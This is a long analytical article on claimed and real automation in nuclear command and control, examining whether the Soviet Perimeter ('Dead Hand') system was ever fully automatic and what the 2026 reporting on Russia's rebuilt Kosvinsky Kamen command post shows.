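# Claimed and Real Automation in Nuclear Command, and the Problem of Bluffing

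## How a nuclear launch order is given and what in it can be automatic

Nuclear command and control is the set of people, procedures, sensors and communications that a state uses to decide whether to use nuclear weapons and to send the order. Some nuclear-armed states say or hint that part of this system would run without people, so their weapons would fire automatically if an enemy killed their leaders. The best-known case is Perimeter, a Soviet backup system, still in Russian service, that sends launch orders by radio from rockets in flight. North Korea has promised an automatic nuclear strike in law, and the publicity for Poseidon, an uncrewed Russian torpedo, raises similar questions about automation in a single weapon.

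Governments keep the workings of nuclear command systems secret, and their public statements often differ from what the systems do. A claim of automation can be true, half true or a bluff, meaning a claim that the speaker knows is false but hopes the adversary will act on. Much of the confusion comes from the word "automatic", which covers both a machine that relays an alarm without waiting for anyone's approval and one that would start a nuclear war with nobody left to stop it.

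### Why states fear losing the power to give the order

Deterrence by retaliation tries to prevent an attack by ensuring that the attacker would suffer unacceptable damage in return. It requires weapons that survive the attack and someone alive and connected to them who can order their use. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) compares the American command system to a nervous system, with more than 250 components linking the president to silo-based missiles, submarines and bombers. If those links are cut, a launch order cannot reach the weapons.

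An attacker may therefore prefer a decapitation strike, which aims to kill the leaders or cut their communications before they can order retaliation, to an attack on the weapons. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) cites a document in which the Soviet military expected only about 15 percent of its mobile missile launchers to survive an attack, and estimated that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. The prospect of decapitation mattered so much because such a force can lose most of its launchers and still deter, provided an order reaches the rest.

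A state's need to protect the launch order depends on when it plans to fire. Launch on warning means firing once sensors report incoming missiles, before any has landed. Launch from under attack means waiting for the first nuclear explosions and firing while more warheads are on their way. Retaliation after a ride-out means absorbing the whole attack and firing with whatever is left. (The US Defense Department uses "launch under attack" for what most people call launch on warning.) On his blog, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), Podvig notes that the American system is based on launch on warning and that most people wrongly assume the Soviet one was too. The Soviet Union settled on riding out an attack around 1970 and began adding the ability to launch from under attack only in the early 1980s.

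His best source for this is Gennady Khromov, who worked with the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission from the 1960s. In handwritten notes that Podvig translated for Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces in 2019, Khromov stated that even the faster kind of Soviet retaliation could begin only after the first nuclear explosions on the country's territory. Geography was a major reason. An intercontinental missile reaches its target in less than thirty minutes, and Soviet radars detected incoming missiles too late to leave the leaders much of that time. But a state that plans to wait for the first explosions before it fires has to assume that its capital may already have been destroyed.

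American planners describe the general difficulty with an "always/never" rule: the forces must always be able to carry out a president's order, and must never launch without one or by accident. Spare command posts and radio links help an order get through and only modestly raise the risk of an unauthorized or accidental launch. Arrangements that let an order go out when the leaders cannot give one raise that risk more, and a machine that sends the order by itself raises it most.

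### The four steps of a launch

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired US Air Force general Jack Shanahan (2025) describes a nuclear launch as the end of a process that involves many systems and can take weeks or, under launch on warning, a few minutes. The Pentagon divides the work into five functions: planning, maintaining the forces, monitoring, decision-making and directing the forces. The first two go on all the time, and the other three make up the launch itself. Sending an order and carrying it out involve different people and machines, so it helps to treat them as separate steps. The launch then has four steps: warning and its assessment, decision, transmission, and execution at the launcher.

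Machines give the first warning of an attack. American satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars then track the missile in mid-flight, so one kind of sensor can confirm the other's readings. In the Soviet system, computers processed the satellite data and graded the alarm on a scale from "a single target" to "a massive launch". Podvig thinks the most serious alarms may have gone up the chain of command automatically, with people evaluating them afterward.

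A false alarm on the night of 26 September 1983 gave some idea of how much of the Soviet early-warning system ran without people. The warning satellites had been in formal service for only nine months. An algorithm reported one American missile launch and a few minutes later several more, and the alarm went automatically to the command centre of the early-warning army and apparently to the General Staff. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, and his crew found no fault in the equipment, but the satellite's visual picture showed no launch, and Petrov reported the alarm as false. Investigators reportedly traced it to software that had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

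People can also set off the warning system. In January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Soviet Far East ran the combat computer in training mode to show a senior party official how it worked, without telling anyone above him. A simulated attack from China appeared at every higher command centre. The army command centre called it off about seven minutes before the first simulated impact. In both cases, machines raised the alarm and passed it up, and people judged whether it was real. Fully automating this step would mean leaving that judgment to machines too.

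At the decision step, an American president who accepts the warning can order a launch at once. Soviet leaders would first send a preliminary command, which made it possible to send a launch order but did not itself launch anything. Podvig explains that in peacetime, Soviet forces could not physically carry out a launch order. Once the General Staff had a validated alarm, its duty officer would set up a conference call, probably with the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they sent the preliminary command from their portable terminals, known as nuclear suitcases.

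Everyone then waited for confirmation of the attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. The leaders could order a launch only after that confirmation, and even then they could decline. Citing an interview with Khromov, Podvig writes that they might have dismissed a single missile, or even a single explosion, as an accident.

The preliminary command also authorised at least one reserve command post to issue the launch order itself, but only if nuclear explosions had occurred and the post had lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. This is the origin of "Dead Hand", the popular name for Soviet and Russian arrangements to retaliate after the leadership is lost. People often use the name loosely for Perimeter, which is only one of the channels that would carry the order.

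Every country uses machines to transmit launch orders. American commanders send coded messages to silos, submarines and bombers from a headquarters in Omaha or from airborne command posts. Cortino and Murphy recount that in the early 1960s the United States also developed a device, carried on an intercontinental missile, to broadcast launch codes if the leadership could no longer transmit them. Perimeter's command rockets do much the same. These transmitters relay an order that a person or a machine has already given, so automatic transmission does not mean that the decision to launch was automatic.

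A crew at the launcher normally receives the order and carries out the launch procedure. Perimeter can bypass the crew. Podvig (2026) writes in *Is the Dead Hand back?* that silo-based missiles that survived an attack would launch automatically on the signal from the command rockets. This does not automate the decision to launch, which the crew never made. Podvig made a similar point in the comments under Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), replying to one of the readers who take crewless launch as proof that the whole system is automatic. He wrote that firing individual missiles without their crews has very little to do with an automatic response. However, crews and their commanders can sometimes spot a bad order, and a launch that bypasses them removes that chance to catch it.

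### What "automatic" can mean

Diplomats usually discuss automation in nuclear command using phrases such as "human in the loop" and "meaningful human control". *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that states have no shared understanding of what these phrases mean. It is more useful to ask who makes the last decision before a launch and how long before the launch they make it.

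In automated mode, machines gather data and transmit orders, but a person makes the final decision. In automatic mode, once someone has switched the system on, it sends the launch order when preset conditions are met, with no further human decision. Russian officers distinguish the two with separate adjectives, *avtomatizirovannyy* and *avtomaticheskiy*. Writers in English often use the two words interchangeably, so their choice of word doesn't reliably show which mode they mean.

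Pre-delegation is authority to launch that leaders give to subordinates in advance, for use under stated conditions. The decision moves down the hierarchy but stays with a person. The transfer of authority may be partly automated. An article in the defence magazine War on the Rocks describes Perimeter as a system that monitored for a nuclear attack and would "automatically delegate" launch authority to a lower-level official if communications failed. In this account, the system automatically changed who could decide, but the official could still choose not to fire. A hasty reader is likely to mistake this for a system that launches missiles automatically.

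Under a standing order, the leaders go further and decide in advance that a launch will follow if a specified condition is met. The people who receive the order check whether the condition holds and then act. No computer need be involved, but if they follow the order exactly, the result is as fixed as in automatic mode. From the outside, an officer under a standing order looks the same as a delegate, with the same bunker and the same key, but only the delegate may assess the situation and decide against launching.

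Someone must also decide when to switch an automatic system on. Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, imagined a doomsday machine that would retaliate automatically and that nobody could stop, and Stanley Kubrick put one in his film *Dr. Strangelove*. Such a machine is always on. The last human decision is to install it, possibly years before it is triggered, and every false alarm in those years could set it off.

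Leaders who switch a system on only in a crisis run that risk for just days or weeks, but an alarm is hardest to dismiss then. In 1985, Oleg Belyakov, who headed the military-industry department of the Soviet Central Committee, complained that a proposal for such a system, which would have fully automated retaliation, had not received enough attention. *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* reproduced the document in which he made the complaint. The top command would have activated the system in a crisis and notified the adversary.

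Self-steering is different from automatic launch because it happens after a person has fired the weapon. A modern ballistic missile guides itself after it leaves the silo, and nobody calls that automatic launch. The same is true of a torpedo such as Poseidon, however far it travels alone. The launch would be automatic only if the weapon could also set off without anyone's order.

| Arrangement | Last human decision | Example |
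|---|---|---|
| Automated mode | A person gives the launch order, using data that machines supply | Soviet practice, as Podvig reconstructs it |
| Automatic mode, always on | The builders install the system, perhaps years earlier | Kahn's doomsday machine |
| Automatic mode, switched on in a crisis | Leaders activate the system, perhaps days earlier | The proposal that Belyakov favoured in 1985 |
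| Pre-delegation | A subordinate with advance authority judges the situation | A reserve command post that has lost its leaders |
| Standing order | Leaders fix the response; subordinates check the condition and obey | An officer who must turn a key when a light comes on |
| Self-steering weapon | A person fires the weapon, which then finds its own way | Any modern ballistic missile |

Real systems combine automatic steps with human decisions. The Soviet system had automatic relaying of at least some alarms, a human preliminary command, advance authority for a reserve post, and silos that could fire without their crews. A person could truthfully describe the whole system as automatic or as firmly under human control, depending on which feature they picked out.

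### The officer and the red light

These definitions are hardest to apply when a person is present but has nothing to decide. Suppose an officer in a deep bunker must turn a key whenever a red light shows. The system is formally in automated mode because a human sends the order. If the light were wired directly to the lock and the officer were removed, the system would be in automatic mode.

Podvig raised this case in September 2026, after press reports about a rebuilt Russian command post inside a mountain in the Urals. A retired general had said the post could work either with an officer or automatically. Podvig argued that the difference is not particularly large for such a post, because its purpose is to issue a launch order when a set of conditions holds. If the officer issues the order whenever they hold, an automatic link would have sent it in the same circumstances and at nearly the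 same moment.

Some evidence from conventional war supports him. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) notes that American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 although human operators were in the loop. Shanahan warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, which he expects to be strong in a crisis, when time is short and the signals are ambiguous. The Patriot cases establish that a person at the controls can fail to act as a check, but they do not show how often a missile officer would obey a false light, because air-defence crews work under different conditions.

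Podvig concludes that the automation worth worrying about is in the assessment of early-warning data, in both the American and the Soviet and Russian systems. In the latter, it is also in the issuing of the preliminary command. Machines already do part of this work. By the time the light in the bunker comes on, someone has unlocked the system, the sensors have reported explosions and the leaders have gone silent. The people with the widest view of events have already missed any error that gets this far.

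Automatic assessment looks more dangerous in the American system than in the Soviet one. If a Russian computer issued a preliminary command by mistake when no attack was under way, nothing would launch, because there would be no explosions and the reserve post would still be in contact with Moscow. Podvig says that if the General Staff had believed the 1983 alarm, the worst result would have been a preliminary command. A launch would also require a further error, such as an accidental explosion or a false report of one, and a loss of communications with the leadership. An American president, by contrast, may have only minutes to act on a mistaken assessment, and can order a launch before any explosion has occurred.

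That gap could be closed by the kind of arrangement Belyakov wanted or by a Russian move to launch on warning. Podvig presumes that leaders would have activated Belyakov's arrangement by issuing the preliminary command at the start of a crisis, before any attack. A launch would then depend on the remaining conditions alone, without the leaders' judgement about a particular alarm, in the weeks when accidents and broken links are most likely. As for launch on warning, Russia's 2020 doctrine reserved the right to use nuclear weapons on reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, and in 2024 Russia extended this to massive launches of other air and space weapons. Podvig suspects that the underlying procedure has not changed.

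An episode from the mid-1970s suggests that officers do not always carry out orders automatically. Valery Yarynich, a former officer of the Soviet missile forces, wrote in his 2003 book on nuclear command and control that a technical malfunction generated an order to go on combat alert. The order went out to about thirty command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces, from the central post down to the divisions. One division followed the procedure and raised its readiness, but all the others recognised the order as a mistake and did not act on it.

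Yarynich called this an erroneous preliminary command, and Podvig repeated the phrase in 2026. In his 2025 paper, Podvig explains that Yarynich used the term in another sense, and that this command only raised the alert level, as commanders would do in a crisis. It did not unlock a launch. Ignoring a doubtful order to go on alert is a much smaller step than ignoring an order to fire, so we cannot tell from this episode what the same officers would have done if ordered to fire. Still, the staff of nearly thirty command centres did not carry out an order that a machine had produced.

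Most of the thirty command centres must have been at the level of missile armies and divisions, which Perimeter's command rockets bypass. A false order sent to the silos by that route would not pass through those centres. Crewless launch, which Podvig treats as a side issue, therefore removes a safeguard that has worked at least once.

Petrov's reasons for doubting the 1983 alarm better show what a person can add. He thought that an attack out of the blue was unlikely, that a real American attack would involve more than a handful of missiles, and that the new satellites were not yet reliable. None of this was in the algorithm's data, so the case is good evidence that a human assessor can draw on knowledge the machine lacks. It is poor evidence that one man saved the world, because Podvig believes that others would probably have recognised the alarm as false without him.

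Russian military authors have described the same division of labour. *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, a 2023 European Leadership Network bibliography, includes an account in which radars and command posts detected a launch, and personnel analysed the missile's flight before making the final decision on whether the detection was valid. Soviet operators doubted their alarms partly because the equipment was bad, and Podvig counts that distrust among the things that kept the country safe. Better sensors would produce fewer false alarms, but they would also give officers less reason to question an alarm.

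The officer under the mountain is in a worse position than Petrov was, because one of the conditions that turns on his light is the loss of contact with everyone he might ask. He could perhaps count the explosions, or wait an hour to see whether Moscow comes back on the line. Whether he may do so depends on his instructions, which no outsider has seen, and Podvig's own writings point to different answers. In 2025 he held that, without the automatic mode, a launch would still require somebody in the chain to assess the whole situation. An officer in that role has delegated authority, and replacing him with an automatic link would remove the last person able to refuse. In 2026 Podvig described a man looking at a lamp, and automating that role would change very little.

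A government could thus truthfully say that its missiles launch automatically even if only its silos are crewless and people still make every decision. It could also mean a standing order to officers, or a machine that stays off until a leader turns it on. Testing such a claim requires finding out which of the four steps runs without people, in which mode, and who switches it on and when.

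## Whether the Soviet Perimeter system was ever fully automatic

The Soviet Union tested Perimeter in November 1984 and put it on combat duty in January 1985. People who have studied the system mostly agree about how its command rockets relayed a launch order, but disagree about what would have made the rockets take off. One Soviet general told American interviewers that sensors would launch them without anyone pushing a button. A colonel who had worked on the system said officers in a bunker had to decide, and an engineer who designed the sensors said the military had rejected them. The evidence suggests that the system the Soviet Union actually ran required a human decision, but it is much less clear whether the leaders could have switched that requirement off.

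### From the leaders' permission to the silos

The American journalist David Hoffman, who wrote *The Dead Hand*, a history of the end of the Cold War arms race, dates the Soviet fear of a decapitating strike to the late 1970s. In an interview with Daily Kos (2009), he tied it to the dispute over missiles in Europe, where the Soviet Union had stationed SS-20s and NATO was preparing to deploy the Pershing II. Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on strategic arms, thought the Pershings must be aimed at the leaders in Moscow, because they could not reach most Soviet missiles.

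Kataev's remark comes from *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), which collected interviews with former Soviet officers, designers and party officials for the Pentagon. Another interviewee, Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had headed the science and technology committee of the Strategic Rocket Forces, thought Soviet communications were poor. A single military cable linked Moscow with the Far East. He calculated that after a full-scale attack the country would manage to launch only 2 percent of its missiles.

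Perimeter was one of several remedies. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in the book *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces*, describes the conditions for a launch without the leaders. The supreme commander had to authorise it in advance, most likely when he issued the preliminary command. Seismic and other detectors had to record the nuclear explosions, and the equipment had to confirm that the command post could no longer reach him. The post could then issue the order with its own launch codes.

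Accounts differ on when the leaders would have given their permission. *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (Khodorkovsky, 2026) says they would have put Perimeter into combat mode once the early-warning system had detected a missile attack. According to the chapter in Podvig's book, they could also activate it before an attack was detected. The system would be live for perhaps half an hour if they waited for a warning, until the warheads landed or failed to arrive, but it might be live for days if they activated it early in a crisis.

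Once permission was given, a duty crew in a protected command post would monitor the situation. Khodorkovsky writes that when the other two conditions were met, the officers gained the authority to make the final decision, and the command rockets would launch only on their order.

The rockets would then fly over the missile fields, transmitting the launch order and the codes for 20 to 50 minutes. They had to survive an attack that might destroy many of the missiles, so the Soviet Union put them in stronger silos. General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the Strategic Rocket Forces' control systems, told Hines and colleagues that these silos could withstand a pressure of 240 kilograms per square centimetre, compared with a little over 100 for ordinary silos. The surviving missiles would launch on the signal without any action by their crews. Submarines and bombers could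 probably receive it too, directly or through relay stations.

Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer and later a researcher at the Brookings Institution, gave the best public account of this equipment at work. His *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993) describes an exercise on 13 November 1984. The General Staff started it with a message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station in the Moscow military district, which sent a launch order to a converted SS-20 at the Kapustin Yar test site. The SS-20 flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to an SS-18, a heavy intercontinental missile, which left its silo and flew to a test range in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked the two missiles, fired 40 minutes apart, and saw nothing remarkable in them.

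The exercise proved that the chain from the radio station to the silo worked, but it could not show what would make the station send the order in a war, because there had been no nuclear explosions and the General Staff was still alive.

### Blair's disclosure and Yarynich's correction

Blair's account of that last point made the system famous. He wrote in the New York Times on 8 October 1993 that the General Staff would send the radio station a "fail deadly" message containing part of the unlock codes, which the General Staff held back to keep lower commanders from launching on their own. The station could then work alone. If electronic devices registered a break in communications and nuclear explosions nearby, the apparatus would form a launch order and transmit it through a buried antenna to command rockets as far as 600 miles away. A small team had to be there to carry out "certain mechanical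 procedures", but the rest was "totally automated".

Even the article that introduced the public to a Soviet doomsday machine described people in the bunker, though in Blair's account they had nothing to decide. The Independent reported the next day that other specialists whom the New York Times had consulted thought his theory unlikely but by no means impossible.

Blair cited Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials who had confirmed key details. Khodorkovsky names his source as Valery Yarynich, the former missile officer who wrote about the mistaken alert of the 1970s. Yarynich had worked directly on nuclear command and control and thought Blair's version needed correcting. He answered Blair in the same newspaper in February 1994, under the title "The Doomsday Machine's Safety Catch". The command rockets did transmit an order that other missiles would carry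 out automatically, but people in a protected post made the final decision.

Blair's own source, Yarynich, rejected the part about the decision, which counts heavily against Blair's version. Yarynich admired the system and had no wish to play it down. History News Network's *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*, an extract from a 2009 Wired article, describes him whispering in a Washington restaurant that Perimeter was "very, very nice" because "we remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military". He seems to have meant that leaders who received a doubtful warning could unlock the system and wait, rather than choose within minutes between firing on a false alarm and losing the chance to fire at all.

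The correction never became as well known as the claim. The Wired article presented Perimeter as a working doomsday device, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation recommended the article to readers with a warning that such a system could turn a single accident into a nuclear holocaust. When the article's writer told James Woolsey, a former CIA director, that the Soviet Union had built a doomsday device, Woolsey said he hoped to God that the Soviets had been more sensible than that, and they had been if Yarynich was right about the crew.

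Blair's later descriptions are easier to reconcile with Yarynich's. In one that a reader quoted under Podvig's 2006 post, Blair wrote that hardened radio stations near Moscow could launch the communications rockets by "remote control", and that the rockets could then launch nearly the whole Russian missile force "without human intervention". The second phrase refers to the crews at the silos, and a person may still operate the remote control. Podvig rightly complained that Blair was mixing different aspects of the problem, though a reader who already believed in a doomsday machine would not have noticed.

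### What Soviet officers and designers told the Pentagon's interviewers

The interviews by Hines and colleagues contain the most direct testimony on either side. The witnesses use "Dead Hand" to mean an automatic trigger that would launch the command rockets, not the rockets themselves.

Korobushin made the boldest claim in December 1992, when he said that a system already in place would automatically launch all the remaining missiles even if an enemy had destroyed every command centre and killed every leader. He said a combination of light, radioactivity and blast pressure would launch the command rockets, and "there was no need for anyone to push a button". When the interviewer asked whether an earthquake might set it off, Korobushin answered, "The system is not on. It is to be activated only during a crisis."

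Kataev explained the mechanism in June 1993. Each command rocket served a nearby cluster of silos and could be launched in two ways. In the first, the central command ordered the launch because too little time remained for normal procedures. In the second, called the Dead Hand, a leader at the centre would release a block on firing, handing control to automatic triggers at the rockets. The triggers would launch the rockets when their sensors detected light, seismic shock, radiation or a change in atmospheric density from nuclear explosions. Kataev expected all the decision makers to be dead by then.

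Colonel General Andrian Danilevich served on the General Staff from 1964 to 1990 and led the team that wrote its secret manual on strategy. Hines and colleagues interviewed him four days after Korobushin, and his account at first sounded similar. He said that after a massive strike that showed up in seismic readings, a missile went up and gave the signal for the automatic use of the remaining weapons. He thought the Americans had the same thing. When the interviewer objected that someone had to push a button to launch the American rocket, Danilevich replied, "Yes, that's right."

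He was much clearer when asked about a system that would retaliate after the leaders and command centres were gone. He said both sides had thought about such systems, but "automation is automation", and it could start a nuclear war by accident. According to him, the Soviet Union rejected the idea and "it was not developed in practice". He also saw little need for it, because mobile missiles and submarines gave the country a reserve that an enemy could hardly destroy, and a tenth of the original arsenal would be enough to cause unacceptable damage.

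Viktor Surikov was deputy director of the missile industry's central research institute from 1976 to 1992. He told Hines and colleagues in September 1993 that he and his subordinates had designed the trigger, with its seismic, light and radiation sensors. His director and Oleg Baklanov, the Central Committee secretary for military industry, approved the design. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on the advice of Korobushin, a general he trusted. As a result, Surikov said, the trigger "was never realized".

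If Surikov was right, Korobushin helped to block the system and later told an American that it was in service. Both accounts can be true only if someone revived the design after Akhromeev rejected it, and neither man mentioned that. Surikov's account is more persuasive, because engineers do not usually invent stories in which the customer refuses their work. Korobushin had a reason to exaggerate, since he brought up the Dead Hand to argue that an American targeting policy aimed partly at Soviet leaders "would have been futile". But he may still have been telling the truth, as he had run the missile forces' control systems and ought to have known what they contained.

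Kataev's support for Korobushin is weaker than it looks. Hines tried to question his witnesses separately so that they would not influence one another, but Korobushin gave his interview in Kataev's office, with Kataev taking part. Six months later, Hines asked Kataev whether "the missiles" had been operational by 1981. Kataev said they definitely were by the early 1980s, but he did not say the same of the trigger. Even for the missiles, his date is rather early, because Perimeter went on combat duty in January 1985.

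When the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, published the testimony, Burr and Savranskaya (2009) summarised it in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. They wrote that several interviewees had described the trigger as deployed for use in a crisis, but that questions remained over whether it ever became fully operational. However, only Korobushin plainly described it as deployed. Hines concluded that the designers had probably taken the trigger past basic research to a design and possibly to prototype tests, but he could not tell whether the Soviet Union had ever fully deployed it.

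The records also differ in quality. The Danilevich interview is a transcript of a tape, while the records of Korobushin and Surikov are summaries that the interviewers wrote from notes. Just before Danilevich said that the idea was rejected, the transcriber could not make out a phrase and guessed at "not being realized", but Danilevich's next sentence removes most of the doubt.

### The version with a timer

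The chapter in Podvig's book describes another automatic design, which used no sensors at the rockets. The supreme commander would activate Perimeter's command post at the first signs of a nuclear attack, starting a countdown. If the post received no order to stop before the countdown ended, the command rockets would launch and the surviving missiles would follow.

The design was quite clever because it promised certain retaliation if a decapitation strike killed the leaders, but let them call off the launch if they learned that the warning was false. It also meant they did not have to decide on retaliation before they knew if the attack was real.

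The timer design's weakness was that a severed cable or faulty receiver could cut a post off from its leaders while they were still alive. If communications failed during a false alarm, the version with a duty crew would launch nothing unless the officers acted, whereas the timer would launch all the missiles unless a message got through. The published description does not mention a check for nuclear explosions, so the design may also have lacked the safeguard on which the rest of the Soviet system relied.

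According to the chapter, the people who decided how to deploy Perimeter considered automatic operation potentially dangerous because the countdown might prove impossible to stop. "By all indications", the Soviet Union never deployed the automatic version. The rockets became a reserve channel, and people at the central command post or a reserve post could launch them under the regular procedure for retaliation.

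David E. Hoffman's *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, a summary of his book, describes an automatic system that would launch all the Soviet missiles if an attack wiped out the leaders. In the book itself, he writes that the leadership considered and rejected a fully automatic version, and that the system that went into service left the last decision to a few duty officers deep underground. His account agrees with Yarynich's but does not independently confirm it, because Hoffman drew on Yarynich.

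The chapter has the same limitation. According to its notes, there is almost no information about the Russian command system, and the description rests on a few unclassified reports. The main source listed is a 1995 book by Blair, followed by two works by Yarynich and a magazine article. The writers who seem to disagree have been reading one another and talking to the same former colonel.

### The Belyakov memorandum

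The best evidence against a working automatic system in the mid-1980s is Belyakov's complaint in 1985 that fully automated retaliation was getting too little attention. He was writing for colleagues, not foreigners, in a review of ways to make the strategic forces more effective, and he called the neglected proposal "extremely important from the military and political point of view".

The plan to notify the adversary when the top command switched on the system appeared only in parentheses. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces paired it with the scene in *Dr. Strangelove* in which an American scientist asks the Soviet ambassador why his country kept its doomsday machine secret. Belyakov had seen that his system, which was meant to frighten an attacker in advance, could do so only if the attacker knew about it.

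Belyakov's 1985 memorandum is strong evidence against the claim that an automatic trigger was already on duty. Perimeter entered service that year, yet Belyakov still described full automation as something to be created. He also headed the department where Kataev worked. If the triggers Kataev described had been in service since the early 1980s, Belyakov would hardly have complained that nobody was paying attention to the idea.

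The document shows that Belyakov complained of neglect, but not that the military considered the proposal and refused it. He was an official on the industrial side, and the General Staff may not have told him everything. His complaint also dates from 1985, so it is not evidence of what happened in 1986.

It is also uncertain which proposal he meant. Three automatic designs appear in the evidence, and no source connects them:

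| Design | How it would be activated | What would launch the rockets | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer, from Podvig's book | The supreme commander activates it at the first signs of attack | No order to stop arrives in time | Planners dropped it as dangerous |
| Sensor trigger, from Kataev, Korobushin and Surikov | Leaders release the block in a crisis | Sensors detect nuclear explosions | Akhromeev rejected it, according to Surikov; in service, according to Korobushin |
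| Belyakov's proposal | The top command activates it in a crisis and tells the adversary | The published passage does not specify | Neglected as of 1985 |

The sensor trigger is the most likely match. Surikov described a design that the missile industry and the party supported and the General Staff refused, and Belyakov's complaint is the sort that the industry's man in the Central Committee would make about it. The dates don't settle the matter. Surikov gave none, and Hines assumed that the refusal came after Akhromeev took over the General Staff in September 1984. But Baklanov became a Central Committee secretary only in 1988. If he already held that post when he approved the design, Akhromeev turned it down in 1988, and Belyakov was writing while the argument was still going on. Either way, the Soviet Union had not adopted the trigger in 1985.

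### Podvig's two statements

Podvig, who published the memorandum, has made two statements that seem incompatible. In 2006 he told a reader of his blog that Perimeter "did not and does not have an 'automatic response'". In September 2026 he wrote that the automatic mode of the rebuilt command post in the Urals was not entirely new, because "it existed back in the 1980s as well". The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system* (2026) quoted the first statement as his long-standing position two days before he published the second.

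Much of the conflict disappears because he was talking about different things in 2006 and 2026. In 2006 he used "Perimeter" to mean the rockets, which he described as "just a communication system". A communication system carries whatever order a command post gives it and has no response of its own, automatic or otherwise. The automatic mode he accepted in 2026 belongs to the command post.

He also changed what he meant by "Dead Hand". In 2006 he used it for the automatic doomsday machine, which the Soviet Union never built. In 2026 he used it for the whole Soviet approach to retaliation after a decapitation strike, which he pointed out nobody had ever deactivated. His earlier statement that the Soviet Union never built the Dead Hand and his later one that it never went away are therefore both correct.

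The rest of the gap is mostly between what the equipment could do and how the Soviet Union used it. Podvig wrote in 2026 that the procedure made it possible "in principle" to leave out any human input after the preliminary command, but that the Soviet Union did not operate the system that way in the 1980s. He called the mode without human input "automated", although by the Russian officers' distinction it is automatic. The equipment in the post already made the necessary checks, and connecting their result to the launch circuit would not have taken much engineering.

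Podvig has drawn two different conclusions from Belyakov's memorandum, which asked for someone "to create" an automatic system. In 2006 he took the wording at face value and concluded that the Soviet Union had never built one. In 2026 he cited the memorandum to show only that the system was not operated in automatic mode, so he assumed that the mode existed. The earlier reading fits the text better, because if the command post had already had an automatic mode, Belyakov would more naturally have asked for permission to use it. Podvig may have had other grounds for the later reading, since he spent years talking to insiders such as Khromov, but he did not give them. He also told the journalists who investigated the Urals post that no documentary evidence shows the Soviet Perimeter ever working in a fully automatic mode.

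### Where the witnesses disagree about facts

The public argument over whether Perimeter was automatic is mostly about what "automatic" means. Blair called it a doomsday machine because surviving missiles would launch with nobody at the silo, while Podvig denied that it had an automatic response because somebody had to order the launch of the command rockets. Each was right about the part of the system he had in mind. Yarynich accepted both points, and his account of the system conflicts least with the other evidence.

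The factual disagreement is narrower. It concerns the command post, and partly whether the Soviet Union ever installed a link there that would launch the rockets without the crew. Korobushin said that it had. Surikov and Danilevich said that it had not, and Belyakov's complaint supports them for 1985. Korobushin would need a good deal of new evidence to make his version credible, at least for the years before 1985. His claim about 1992 is harder to refute, because none of the others described a decision or an inspection from the last years of the Soviet Union.

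Blair and Yarynich also differed on what the crew could do. Blair described a team carrying out mechanical procedures, while Yarynich described officers making the final decision. Both may have been describing the same crew, since only its unpublished instructions would show whether it had a standing order or the authority to refuse. Yarynich is the better witness because he worked on the system, but without those instructions his correction is only one knowledgeable man's account of how the officers were supposed to behave.

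No one has published the technical design of the command post, which would show whether it had a switch for automatic mode. Podvig's book leaves that possibility open. After explaining why the Soviet Union had abandoned automatic launch, the chapter adds that guaranteed launch may have been one of the functions reserved for a superhardened command centre inside Yamantau, a mountain in the Urals. The Soviet Union began building another post in 1982, under the mountain Kosvinsky Kamen, and Russia has recently rebuilt it.

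## What the modernised Perimeter system can do today

Russia has extensively rebuilt the command post under Kosvinsky Kamen, and a retired general who worked on its controls has written that it can now retaliate in automatic mode. Journalists brought the rebuilding and the general's claim to a wide audience in September 2026. The evidence indicates that Russia never gave up the Dead Hand, although much of the coverage announced its return. It is less clear whether the automatic mode is new, and no public evidence shows whether Russia's leaders would use it.

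### The investigation into Object 1335

The post, which the Russian military calls Object 1335, lies near the village of Kytlym in the northern Urals. Danwatch, a Danish investigative outlet, examined it together with The Sunday Times and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group that Khodorkovsky founded. According to Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026), the reporters copied more than two million documents from a public database of Russian military purchases over many months in 2024. The authorities repeatedly tried to restrict access, but the reporters got round the restrictions with computer scripts and servers in Russia, Kazakhstan and Belarus. The Insider puts the total at about 2.5 million documents and public records, including procurement files from as early as 2011.

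Much of this material should not have been public. The Moscow Times (2025), covering an earlier investigation by Danwatch and Der Spiegel, wrote that Russia had set up a closed database for approved contractors, but officials kept attaching sensitive documents to open tenders. The two outlets found such blueprints as late as mid-2024. Carelessness explains the leak better than a plan to frighten foreigners, because thousands of orders for cable and light fittings are an unlikely way to publicise a nuclear command system.

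The reporters also studied satellite images and photographs that Russian soldiers had posted, and interviewed former soldiers from the base and a Russian major general. The images show a new road and large heaps of rock from inside the mountain. *Russia Modernised the Soviet Nuclear Circuit "Perimeter"* (2026), a summary of the investigation in the Russian history magazine Rodina, adds that the researchers believe six new entrances have appeared.

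| Item | Amount | Period | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
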